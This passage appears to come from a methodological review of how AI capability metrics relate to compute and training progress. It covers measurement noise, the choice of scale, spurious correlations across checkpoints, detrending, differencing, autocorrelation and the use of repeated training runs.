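In a hypothetical set of models, true log compute has a standard deviation of 1 (a factor of ten) and true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Epoch AI's confident compute estimates have a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, which is an error of about 0.29 on the log scale, so their reliability is 1/(1 + 0.29²), or 0.92. With the multiple-choice noise above, the reliability of the scores is 100/(100 + 2.9²), also 0.92. A true correlation of 0.95 would appear as 0.88. If the compute estimates were instead speculative, with an interval of a factor of 31 either way, and the true scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reliabilities would fall to 0.55 and 0.52, and the same true correlation would appear as 0.51.

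Random error affects the slope differently from the correlation. Random error in the scores makes the slope less certain but does not bias it. Random error in log compute shrinks the slope in proportion to the reliability of the compute estimates, so an analyst using the speculative estimates would, on average, find a slope about 55% of the true one. One can also solve the formula for the true correlation, but only with accurate estimates of the reliabilities. For example, an observed correlation of 0.90 with assumed reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 gives an impossible correlation of 1.06.

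In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined how much such noise matters on 30 benchmarks. They defined noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last checkpoints, divided by the average score. On ARC-Challenge, scores for models with a billion parameters ranged over 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints. To test whether noise between checkpoints reflects other randomness in training, they trained ten models of this size with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between runs.

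They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of models with similar compute, again divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often small models ranked two training datasets in the same order as larger models did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise predicted this alone. Noise in the final scores of a 13-billion-parameter model also correlated at 0.65 with the error of scaling-law forecasts for that model. This is expected, because even a perfect law can't predict whether the last checkpoint will score above or below the trend.

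Adding questions does not always improve a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of the subjects in MMLU had a better ratio than the full test. Changing the metric usually helped more. They replaced accuracy with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the right answer divided by its length, which ignores the wrong choices. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The forecast error for the 13-billion-parameter model fell on 73% of the benchmarks. It fell from 23.6% to 1.0% on MBPP, but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

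However, a good forecast of bits per byte may not give a good forecast of accuracy, because more likely answers are not always more often correct. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the log-probability of models' answers with their correctness and found a near-perfect positive correlation on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but a negative one on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The paper compared answers rather than levels of compute, but its results suggest checking the link between likelihood and correctness on each benchmark before relying on it.

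### Scales without natural units

In the exact-match example, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points to the chance of getting each token right, which looks like steady progress. The exact-match score, which requires all five tokens to be right, rises by 14 points and then 42, which looks like acceleration. Measured as ratios, the same exact-match scores grow 5.4-fold and then 3.5-fold, which looks like a slowdown.

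Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure can settle such disagreements. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires an interval scale, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A test score puts models in a rough order of ability, but the unknown function from ability to score may be steep in some places and flat in others. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale doesn't change the order of the models or the Spearman correlation with compute, but it does change the slope, curvature and acceleration, and to a lesser degree Pearson's coefficient.

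Item response theory produces an ability scale, but the spacing on that scale comes from the curve the analyst assumes. Lewis points to a test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where an S-shaped curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted benchmark scores about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Epoch AI treats its combined index as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, a measure of AI progress from the research non-profit METR. The same steady progress would therefore be a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon.

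*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, that single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it is 1.3 doublings of the time horizon.

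METR plots horizons against release date and not compute, but a chart against compute would have the same vertical axis. The basic calculation is

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time, α depends on the model, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve that could only rise or stay level, and let the data determine its shape.

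The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch were about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates differed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, which are already wide. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions.

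The order of the models depends much less on the shape of the curve, because a model with higher estimated ability always gets a longer horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, while their own horizons matched less well. METR's chart may therefore show ability on this set of tasks better than it shows task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the chart's exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay straight for tasks longer than those in the set.

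Nguyen and Fithian's work also supports the reply to Lewis that some scales predict better than others. Lewis concedes this for chess, where ratings now use a different curve because the old one predicted too few upsets. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their methods to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted success on the rest. Their two methods beat a standard version of METR's on all twelve measures of accuracy, although the differences for most individual models were too small to be conclusive.

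If one conversion from human time to difficulty predicts results better than another, that is a good reason to prefer it. The resulting unit still measures the odds of success on METR's tasks, not capability in general. This may be enough for forecasting scores from compute, because a scale on which ability is linear in log compute is useful if it correctly predicts larger models' scores. A claim that capability itself is accelerating needs more support. If the acceleration disappears on another scale that predicts results equally well, the data cannot show that it is more than a product of the chosen scale.

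## Metrics that rise together during one training run

Model size is fixed within a training run, so if every step covers the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to the step number. A correlation between a benchmark score and compute is then also a correlation between the score and elapsed training. The Spearman coefficient would be the same if the analyst replaced compute with the step number or the hours since the run began.

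Many things besides compute change during a training run. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters whose developers changed the training data twice. The first 6.3 trillion tokens came from one corpus and the next 4.2 trillion from an updated corpus with more mathematics and code. For the last 1.2 trillion, the developers mixed in material meant to improve question answering and lengthened the text passages. By the usual approximation, the run had used 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP at the first switch and 6.0 × 10²³ by the end. If the model's mathematics score rose between those two points, the cause could be the extra compute, the extra mathematics or both.

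The learning rate also changes during a run, and loss falls faster once the rate starts to drop, as *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes. Metrics that depend on loss may therefore all turn upwards at the same point. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how strong such a factor can be. Liu, Xie and colleagues made a tiny change to each of ten checkpoints from one run, then measured how far the altered copy's training updates differed from the original's after 200 more steps. The learning rate alone correlated with this difference at 0.984, compared with 0.640 for their proposed sensitivity score.

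Abilities can also weaken or disappear during a run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a dip in which a model does worse than it does earlier or later in training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that a capability present midway through training can be gone from the final model without any sign in the loss curve. An ability can therefore change a lot during a run even if its correlation with compute is low.

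### Two unrelated metrics that correlate at 0.90

Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints and tracks two metrics, A and B. Each climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in A is independent of the noise in B. Twenty evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.092, and the noise adds 0.010, so the expected correlation is about

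r = 0.092 / (0.092 + 0.010) = 0.90

The numerator is the variance that the two metrics share, which comes entirely from the linear trend. If the analyst fits a line to each metric, subtracts it and correlates the residuals, the result is about 0, give or take 0.24 by chance.

The raw correlation would rise to 0.99 if the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.03, and fall to 0.51 if the standard deviation were 0.3, although A and B are equally unrelated in all three cases. Adding test questions or smoothing the curves also raises the correlation, because it reduces the noise around the shared trend.

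Suppose A is reading comprehension and B is the ability to solve mathematical word problems. The correlation of 0.90 gives almost no reason to believe that the model learned to solve word problems because it learned to read. Reading comprehension would correlate about as highly with any other skill that improved steadily during the run, such as recalling capital cities, so we would expect a similar coefficient with or without a causal link. It helps a little if reading improves first, because this rules out word-problem skill as the cause of that early improvement. But a third factor could still have produced both skills, one sooner than the other.

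### A near-perfect correlation from real checkpoints

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, looked for geometric signs that a model will perform well on unfamiliar data. A trained network represents each input as a point in a high-dimensional space, and their metrics describe the shape of the cloud these points form, such as how fragmented it is or how many loops it has. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify research papers by subject, using the citations between papers, and then tested it on papers from later years. They saved a checkpoint every 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which gave 21 per run.

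Within one run, the metrics that Hazratian and colleagues plotted had Spearman correlations of about 0.97 to 0.98 with accuracy on the later papers. They attribute these correlations mainly to "shared temporal dynamics" and treat them as a consistency check. Controlling for the epoch supports this explanation, since it changed the correlation for a measure of fragmentation from +0.96 to −0.21 and the correlation for a measure of loops from +0.94 to +0.21. Both are smaller in magnitude than 0.37, the threshold they use for significance with 21 checkpoints.

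The raw correlations show that the metrics and accuracy changed in nearly the same order during training, so someone could use the metrics to sort unlabeled checkpoints from this run by date. The correlations don't show that the geometry improved accuracy, or that the metrics could pick the better of two models trained for equally long. Even for choosing a checkpoint within this run, the epoch number would work almost as well and requires no extra computation.

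The main result in *TopoGeoScore* is a correlation of −0.945 between a learned score (lower is better) and accuracy on a new set of images. This result also comes from 21 checkpoints of one run, so it needs the same comparison with the epoch number before it is treated as evidence about geometry.

### Removing the trend

The first remedy is detrending, as in the example above. The analyst fits each metric to the training step, keeps the residuals (the distances from the fitted line) and correlates those. With a straight line, this is the same as calculating a partial correlation:

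r(A,B | t) = [r(A,B) − r(A,t) · r(B,t)] / √{[1 − r(A,t)²] · [1 − r(B,t)²]}

In the example, each metric has a correlation of 0.95 with the training step, t. The product of these two correlations is 0.90, and subtracting it from the raw correlation between the metrics, also 0.90, leaves 0.

A similar check is to include the training step as an additional variable in a regression. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) used both detrending and this kind of regression on three runs of an image-generating model. A score based on the model's gradients remained positively associated with the model's loss after detrending, and it still helped to predict loss when the regression included the step.

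Detrending assumes that the analyst has chosen the right shape for the trend. Learning curves usually flatten, and subtracting a straight line does not remove a shared bend. For example, if A and B both follow the curve 2t − t² as t runs from 0 to 1, they rise quickly and then level off. After linear detrending, they still correlate at about 0.4 if each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and at about 0.7 if the standard deviation is 0.05. Removing a quadratic trend would bring both correlations to about 0. A sudden change in the data or the learning rate can also leave shared residuals.

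One way to keep a shared slow trend from inflating a correlation is to subtract a straight line within short windows, where the trend is nearly straight. To find when a training run and a slightly altered copy stop moving together, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) compares their accuracy in windows of 20 epochs, after subtracting a line from each. It then checks each correlation against 250 correlations generated to show what chance would produce.

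Detrending can also remove a real effect. Suppose better reading causes better word-problem scores, and both improve at a constant rate. Detrending then removes the whole effect along with the line, and the residuals contain only measurement noise. The correlation would be 0.90 before detrending and 0 after it, just as it was for the two unrelated metrics. A result near zero therefore means only that the run provides no evidence of a link beyond the common trend, and a link may still exist. More flexible curves increase this risk, since a curve with enough terms will fit every rise and fall in the data and leave nothing to correlate.

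### Correlating changes

The second remedy, differencing, correlates the change in A from one checkpoint to the next with the change in B. A straight-line trend adds the same amount to every change, so it doesn't affect the correlation, and the analyst doesn't need to fit a curve.

The method assumes that any effect shows up within the interval between checkpoints. If word-problem scores respond to better reading only five checkpoints later, comparing changes over single intervals will mostly miss the link. Like detrending, differencing removes a steady causal effect along with the steady trend. It also magnifies noise. In the straight-line example, each metric rises by only 0.05 per interval, while the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. Longer intervals help with both noise and delays, but they leave fewer separate changes to compare.

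Differencing does not remove every shared trend either. If two metrics both improve quickly at first and slowly later, their changes both shrink over time. For example, if two otherwise unrelated metrics follow the curve 2t − t² with noise of 0.02, their changes correlate at about 0.5.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a real case of this. They followed 144 components of Pythia-1B through 154 checkpoints. Most were attention heads, which bring in information from other words in the text. To test whether each component's sensitivity tracked its importance, they measured how sharply the model's predictions responded to small changes in the component's weights, and how much the predictions changed when they switched the component off.

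Ji and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.59 between the raw values of a component's sensitivity and its importance. This fell to 0.15 after they controlled for the training step, loss and the size of the weights. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, with the same controls, the correlation was 0.51. Most of that came from changes across the whole model rather than from a link specific to each component. When they deliberately mismatched the pairs, the correlation was 0.50 between each component's sensitivity and the median importance of all the components, and 0.26 between its sensitivity and the importance of a randomly chosen other component.

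A second measure, which describes how the predictions respond when researchers scale a component's output up or down, passed the same test. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in that component's importance and at 0.12 with changes in the median. Mismatched pairs are an easy way to check any within-run correlation. For example, an analyst who thinks reading ability improves word-problem skill can test whether reading ability correlates just as well with knowledge of capital cities.

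### Changing the supposed cause

Detrending and differencing only work if each series varies around its trend. Within a run, compute grows by the same amount at every step, so its residuals are all zero and its changes are all equal. The two methods can therefore test for a link between two capability metrics, but not between a metric and compute. Researchers have to alter the training to separate the effect of compute from the effects of other things that change during a run.

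*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) separates the effect of the learning rate from the effect of compute. The experiment trains a checkpoint of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 more steps in two versions. One version keeps the learning rate constant throughout, while the other keeps it constant for 1,000 steps and then lowers it to zero. At every step the two versions have used the same amount of compute, so compute cannot explain a systematic difference between them.

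Researchers can also intervene on something inside the model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and soon afterwards the model's scores on a grammar test started to climb. To test whether the first change was necessary for the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised this kind of attention. The model then failed to develop the more complex grammatical abilities.

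This is much better evidence than the order of events. It also showed that more of the supposed cause was not always better, which the matching curves could not show. When Chen and colleagues rewarded grammatical attention throughout training, the model improved faster at first but ended up worse. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps improved later results, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Across runs with different random starting points, they found no correlation between grammatical attention and ability, even though suppressing that attention blocked the ability.

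Other experiments intervene on the training data or the model's parameters. *Natural Ungrokking* changes how often gendered pronouns appear in a small synthetic corpus, to test what makes a model keep or lose a rule for interpreting pronouns. *Copying Before Suppression* transplants parameters from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, to test whether a computation learned later can repair the earlier model.

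All such experiments assume that the intervention changes the supposed cause and little else. A penalty on attention may damage the model in other ways, which would make the suppressed feature look more important than it is. An intervention can also leave the score unchanged even though the feature normally produces the ability, if the model finds another way to do the task. Chen and colleagues saw signs that strategies compete in this way, since the suppressed model picked up an alternative strategy earlier than the ordinary model did.

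### Ninety fine-tuning runs

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, combined all three remedies. They studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a particular task, to learn why accuracy on the training examples often keeps rising after accuracy on new examples has levelled off. They propose that a model first learns patterns shared by many examples and later relies on details peculiar to a few, which are less useful on new data.

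To measure this, they took a fixed set of 128 training examples and calculated each one's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss for that example. They ignored the signs and scaled the values to add up to 1. The result, qᵢ, describes how example i's influence is spread over the parameters. Their main measure is the average squared distance of these patterns from their mean, q̄:

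D = (1/n) Σ ‖qᵢ − q̄‖²

D is zero if every example affects the same parameters in the same proportions, and it grows as the patterns diverge.

Researchers fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs per combination, for a total of 90. They calculated the correlation between D and the accuracy gap within each run, then averaged the correlations. Because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, they treated each run as one observation.

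| What they correlated | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| After removing a linear trend | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
| After removing a quadratic trend | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| After removing a logarithmic trend | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

The linear result would not be enough on its own, because two unrelated metrics with the same bend can correlate at about 0.7 after linear detrending, as in the earlier example. Quadratic and logarithmic detrending, which allow for flattening curves, reduce the coefficient by almost half. The coefficient is still positive in most runs, and the changes over one epoch are consistent with this. The evidence for a link beyond elapsed training is therefore good, though the link is much weaker than 0.841 suggests. It is weakest for Qwen3-1.7B, the largest of the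 three models, with a mean of 0.323 after quadratic detrending.

A second result from Li and colleagues shows how uninformative the raw correlation is. In experiments on artificial data, they compared D with the gap in loss instead of the gap in accuracy. The raw correlation averaged 0.830, close to the 0.841 above, and was positive in all 15 runs. After linear detrending, it averaged −0.145 and was positive in only 6 runs.

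They then intervened in training, again on the artificial data, by moving the size of each example's gradient towards its batch average. This should make the examples' influence more alike. They started from saved copies of the same model and compared each altered copy with an unaltered one that had seen the same data. At full strength, the median change in the accuracy gap was −0.5 percentage points when the intervention began at the start of training, −3.7 when it began at 50% training accuracy, −7.3 at 75%, −11.8 at 87.5% and −4.9 at 93.75%. This fits their prediction that differences between examples matter mainly late in training.

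The intervention, which makes the gradients more alike, may have narrowed the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones simply by slowing late training. In a repeat with five training runs, it reduced accuracy on the training examples by 5.4 points and on new examples by 1.0 point, so the gap shrank mostly because the model fitted its training data less well. Anything that holds back late training could have a similar effect. Comparing altered and unaltered copies at the same training accuracy would show whether the intervention does more than slow the model down.

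## How many independent observations a run contains

The checkpoints of a run are not independent, even after removing a shared trend, because each checkpoint is the previous one plus a little more training. If a model is unusually good at reading comprehension for its stage at step 50,000, it will probably still be unusually good at step 51,000, so the later score adds little new information. A hundred checkpoints from one run provide much less information than a hundred separately trained models. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, so they make a correlation from a single run look far more certain than it is.

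### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. An analyst measures it between neighbouring scores by pairing each score with the one before it and calculating the correlation across the pairs. Daily temperatures have high autocorrelation because a warm day usually follows another warm day, while rolls of a die have none.

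The simplest model of such a series is called first-order:

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here xₜ is the metric's distance from its average or trend at checkpoint t, eₜ is a new random disturbance, and a is the share of the previous checkpoint's deviation that persists. With a = 0.95, a deviation of 2 points shrinks on average to 1.9 by the next checkpoint and takes about 14 checkpoints to halve.

Suppose two unrelated metrics have autocorrelations a and b. If their n pairs of values were independent, the variance of the correlation between them would be about 1/n. For first-order series it is larger by a factor of (1 + ab)/(1 − ab), according to a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall that Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, use. The effective sample size is the number of independent pairs that would give the same variance:

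n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

For 100 checkpoints and a = b = 0.95, ab is 0.9025, and n_eff is 100 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 5. The table gives n_eff for other values of a and b, also with 100 checkpoints.

| Autocorrelation of both metrics | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of r by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.44 |
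| 0.99 | 1 | 1.00 |

To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.20 in absolute value with 100 independent observations, and about 0.88 with five. A correlation of 0.6 between two detrended metrics would therefore be very strong evidence of a relationship with 100 independent observations, but not significant with five.

The effective sample size falls far below the number of checkpoints only if both metrics are strongly autocorrelated. If a is 0.95 but b is only 0.2, the 100 checkpoints are still worth about 68 independent observations.

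The approximation fails when autocorrelation is very high. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, and if all values in that range were equally likely, their variance would be 1/3. When n_eff falls below 3, the formula gives a larger variance than that, and chance correlations can no longer form a single peak around zero. Granger and Newbold calculate that this happens with 20 observations when both autocorrelations exceed 0.86. For 100 observations, the limit is about 0.97. The last row of the table is beyond that limit, so the 1 there is best read as a warning that the correlation is uninformative.

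The formula also assumes that each metric fluctuates around a fixed level, so the analyst has to remove any trend first. It assumes that autocorrelation fades at a constant rate as checkpoints get further apart. If it doesn't, a more general version uses the autocorrelations at every distance k, written aₖ and bₖ:

n_eff = n/(1 + 2Σaₖbₖ)

The analyst has to estimate a and b from the same run, and short series give estimates that are too low. With 100 checkpoints and a true value of 0.95 for both, the typical estimate is about 0.91, which raises the calculated n_eff from 5 to 9.

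### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gives an early example of this problem. It compares the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate, for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. The usual test, which treats the 46 years as independent observations, puts the odds against such a correlation arising by chance at many millions to one.

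A common explanation was that both series depended on time. Yule found this unsatisfying because time is not a cause. He argued that the correlation was a fluke, and that the usual test badly underestimates how often such flukes occur. Two waves of the same length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other, have zero correlation over a full cycle. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1, depending on whether the lines slope the same way. Forty-six years of data may cover only a short stretch of a slow process, and the same may be true of one training run.

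Yule tested the idea by drawing numbers at random, building pairs of unrelated series from them and correlating ten values at a time. Some series were the random numbers themselves. Others were random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. In a third, smoother type, successive steps were correlated, so a rise tended to follow a rise. Yule calculated 600 correlations for each type.

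| Type of series | Correlations beyond 0.8 in either direction | Beyond 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 12% | 3% |
| Smoother walks | 58% | 37% |

To make the smoother walks, Yule used the sum of 11 successive random numbers as each step. This is equivalent to smoothing a random walk over a window of 11 values. Analysts often smooth checkpoint curves in the same way to make them easier to read. If they then correlate the smoothed curves, a high coefficient is much more likely to arise by chance.

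Granger and Newbold studied the problem in regression, which predicts one series from one or more others. They generated two independent random walks of 50 values each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5 of the 100 cases, but it found one in about three-quarters of them. They estimated that the threshold for the test statistic should have been 11.2 instead of the usual value of about 2.

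They then varied the number of explanatory series and tried random walks with independent noise added to each value. The noisy version is closer to benchmark scores, which also contain measurement error. The table shows how often the test wrongly found a relationship.

| Explanatory series | Random walks | Changes in random walks | Walks with noise | Changes in walks with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
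| 1 | 76% | 8% | 64% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% | 82% | 7% |
| 5 | 96% | 6% | 90% | 13% |

Differencing, which replaces levels with changes, removes most of the false positives. In a real example from Granger and Newbold, a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one type of spending had an adjusted R² of 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes.

These rates don't apply directly to training runs, because a random walk has no tendency to return to any level, while a benchmark score stays between 0 and 100% and training moves it in a fairly predictable direction. But the same test also fails for series that only resemble random walks. With 50 values and autocorrelations of 0.95, the effective sample size is below 3.

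McCallum's *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* points out that spurious regressions usually leave strongly autocorrelated residuals, which a careful researcher would notice and correct for. In simulations of several typical cases, the corrected tests had nearly the right error rates. This is a good defence of regression with proper checks, but it offers little support to a study that reports only r and the number of checkpoints, because readers can't inspect the residuals.

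### Saving checkpoints more often

Saving more checkpoints from a run adds almost no information, because closer checkpoints are more alike, and this almost exactly offsets their greater number. The next table uses the same run as before, in which 100 evenly spaced checkpoints have an autocorrelation of 0.95, and changes only how often the team saves the model.

| Checkpoints saved | Autocorrelation between neighbours | Effective sample size |
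|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 5.1 |

Ten checkpoints are nearly as useful as a thousand for judging whether two slow movements coincided by accident, because the run contains the same few slow movements however often it is saved. Saving more often does help to date a sudden change, and averaging neighbouring scores reduces measurement noise.

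Doubling the length of a run doubles the effective sample size if the metrics keep behaving in the same way, but this doesn't hold for random walks. According to Johansen's *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (2007), Yule's simulations suggested that correlations between some independent series never settle towards a fixed value as the series get longer, and the econometrician Peter Phillips later worked out the limiting distributions of these correlations.

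### Repairs that create their own patterns

Removing a trend from data can introduce autocorrelation that was not there before. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) nearly misread their results for this reason in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*. Their method saves compute by skipping updates for training examples whose loss has stopped changing. The method assumes that the noise in an example's loss is independent from one epoch to the next, so they checked this on a small image classifier.

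They removed the trend from each example's loss by subtracting a five-epoch moving average. The residuals had an autocorrelation of −0.298 between neighbouring epochs and −0.348 between epochs two apart. They calculated that the same procedure gives −0.30 and −0.35 on pure noise, so the autocorrelation could come from the detrending alone and was not the strong evidence against the assumption that it first seemed to be.

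Subtracting a five-epoch average from a value leaves 0.8 of that value minus 0.2 of each of its four neighbours. The variance of this residual, in units of the noise variance, is 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80. Residuals from neighbouring epochs share four of the original values, and summing the products of their weights gives a covariance of −0.24. Dividing by the variance gives an autocorrelation of −0.30. For residuals two epochs apart, the covariance is −0.28 and the autocorrelation is −0.35.

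Shoeb and colleagues repeated the check with straight-line detrending and found autocorrelations of −0.025 and −0.023. Pure noise gives about −0.021 and −0.019 under this detrending, which leaves only about −0.004 unexplained in each case. With about 1.9 million pairs of values, the results were still distinguishable from zero, but they were too small to matter for the researchers' method.

Differencing has a similar side effect. If a checkpoint's score is too high by chance, the change leading up to it is too large and the change after it is too small. Successive changes in purely random scores therefore have a correlation of −0.5, which by the general formula cuts the effective sample size by a third. This correlation also explains why Granger and Newbold still found about twice the expected number of false positives for changes in noisy random walks.

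Another risk is fitting a trend to a series that has none. A random walk often looks like a trend over a short stretch, and subtracting a line from it leaves residuals that are still strongly autocorrelated. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, analysed how regression estimates and tests behave when the analyst wrongly includes a trend. Analysts can guard against all these artefacts with a practical method that Shoeb and colleagues used, which is to apply the whole procedure to artificial data with no relationship in it and compare the output with the real result.

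### Ten checkpoints from one trajectory

In Liu and colleagues' study of sensitivity in pretraining, the divergence between the original and slightly altered copies correlated at 0.984 with the learning rate and at 0.640 with the study's sensitivity score. Both correlations come from ten checkpoints of a single 5,000-step run.

In that run, the learning rate predicted the outcome better than the sensitivity score did, so 0.640 is weak evidence that the score measures anything beyond the stage of training. The figures don't show that the learning rate caused the differences, because anything else that declined steadily during the run would also correlate highly with the outcome.

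Liu and colleagues also report a partial correlation of 0.692 (p = 0.057) between their score and how fast the two copies moved apart, after controlling for the learning rate and the size of the updates. The ordinary correlation was 0.731. The earlier figure of 0.640 is for a different outcome, so 0.692 is not an improvement on it.

The p-value means that, if the score and the growth rate were unrelated after these controls, a partial correlation at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, and the calculation treats the ten checkpoints as independent. If autocorrelation reduced them to the equivalent of eight independent checkpoints, the same coefficient would have a p-value of about 0.13. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nearby checkpoints share a history and say that the sign-flip test they applied to their predictions does not establish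 a reliable advantage.

They then trained the model from three different random starting points and tested whether the score helped predict results in a run they had left out. Adding the score to a prediction based on simple measures, such as the learning rate and current loss, reduced the error by 4.0% for the distance between updates and by 6.3% for disagreements over the next word. However, it increased the error by 4.1% for early growth and by 3.4% for the distance between the models' weights.

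None of these differences could have been significant. The test reverses the sign of each run's result in every possible combination and counts how many combinations give an overall result at least as extreme as the real one. Three runs give only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. A team would need at least six runs to get below 0.05, however many checkpoints it saved from each.

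In all three runs, the copies diverged 11 to 46 times more from a high-scoring checkpoint than from a low-scoring one. In the first run, the two values were 0.960 and 0.039. But the high-scoring checkpoints came from steps 1,500 to 3,500 and the low-scoring ones from steps 4,000 to 5,000, when the learning rate was lower. When Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints from different runs at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and losses, the median difference in divergence was only 0.003. The large contrast therefore seems to come mostly from the stage of training.

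### Repeating the run

The remedy is to count each run as one observation. A team trains the same model several times with different random starting weights and data orders, then calculates the correlation within each run. Li and colleagues did this with their 90 fine-tuning runs.

Repeating a run shows whether a result was a fluke, but it doesn't remove a trend that every run shares. The two unrelated metrics that correlated at 0.90 in the earlier example would do so again in every repeat, because both rise each time. To test for a link, the analyst can compare different runs at the same step and check whether those ahead on reading comprehension are also ahead on word problems. The runs have all used the same compute at that step, so neither compute nor elapsed training can produce the correlation.

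Few teams can afford many full pretraining runs, so public collections are valuable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, nine for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. Although this makes more than 7,000 checkpoints in total, a claim about models of one size rests on only ten independent observations, one per run.

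Average accuracy and the main phases of training were mostly consistent between runs of the same size. Performance began to improve noticeably after about 1,000 steps, and the models' internal representation of grammar and meaning was close to its final quality by about 10,000. Answers to individual questions were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement) and found only about 0.5 at the end of training. Two runs with nearly the same accuracy can therefore get different questions right.

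Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, were exceptions to the general stability. Their loss jumped during training, their accuracy fell sharply, and their final scores were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A team that had trained only one model of this size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these runs. It might have noticed the jump in the loss, but without other runs it couldn't have told how far the final scores were from normal.

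The same two runs show that ten observations can still mislead. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised how statistics of the weights changed during each run and used the summary to predict final accuracy. R² was 0.99 at 410 million parameters but ranged from 0.03 to 0.75 at the four smaller sizes, which had no such outliers. The fit at 410 million is probably near-perfect largely because the two failed runs supply most of the variation in accuracy.

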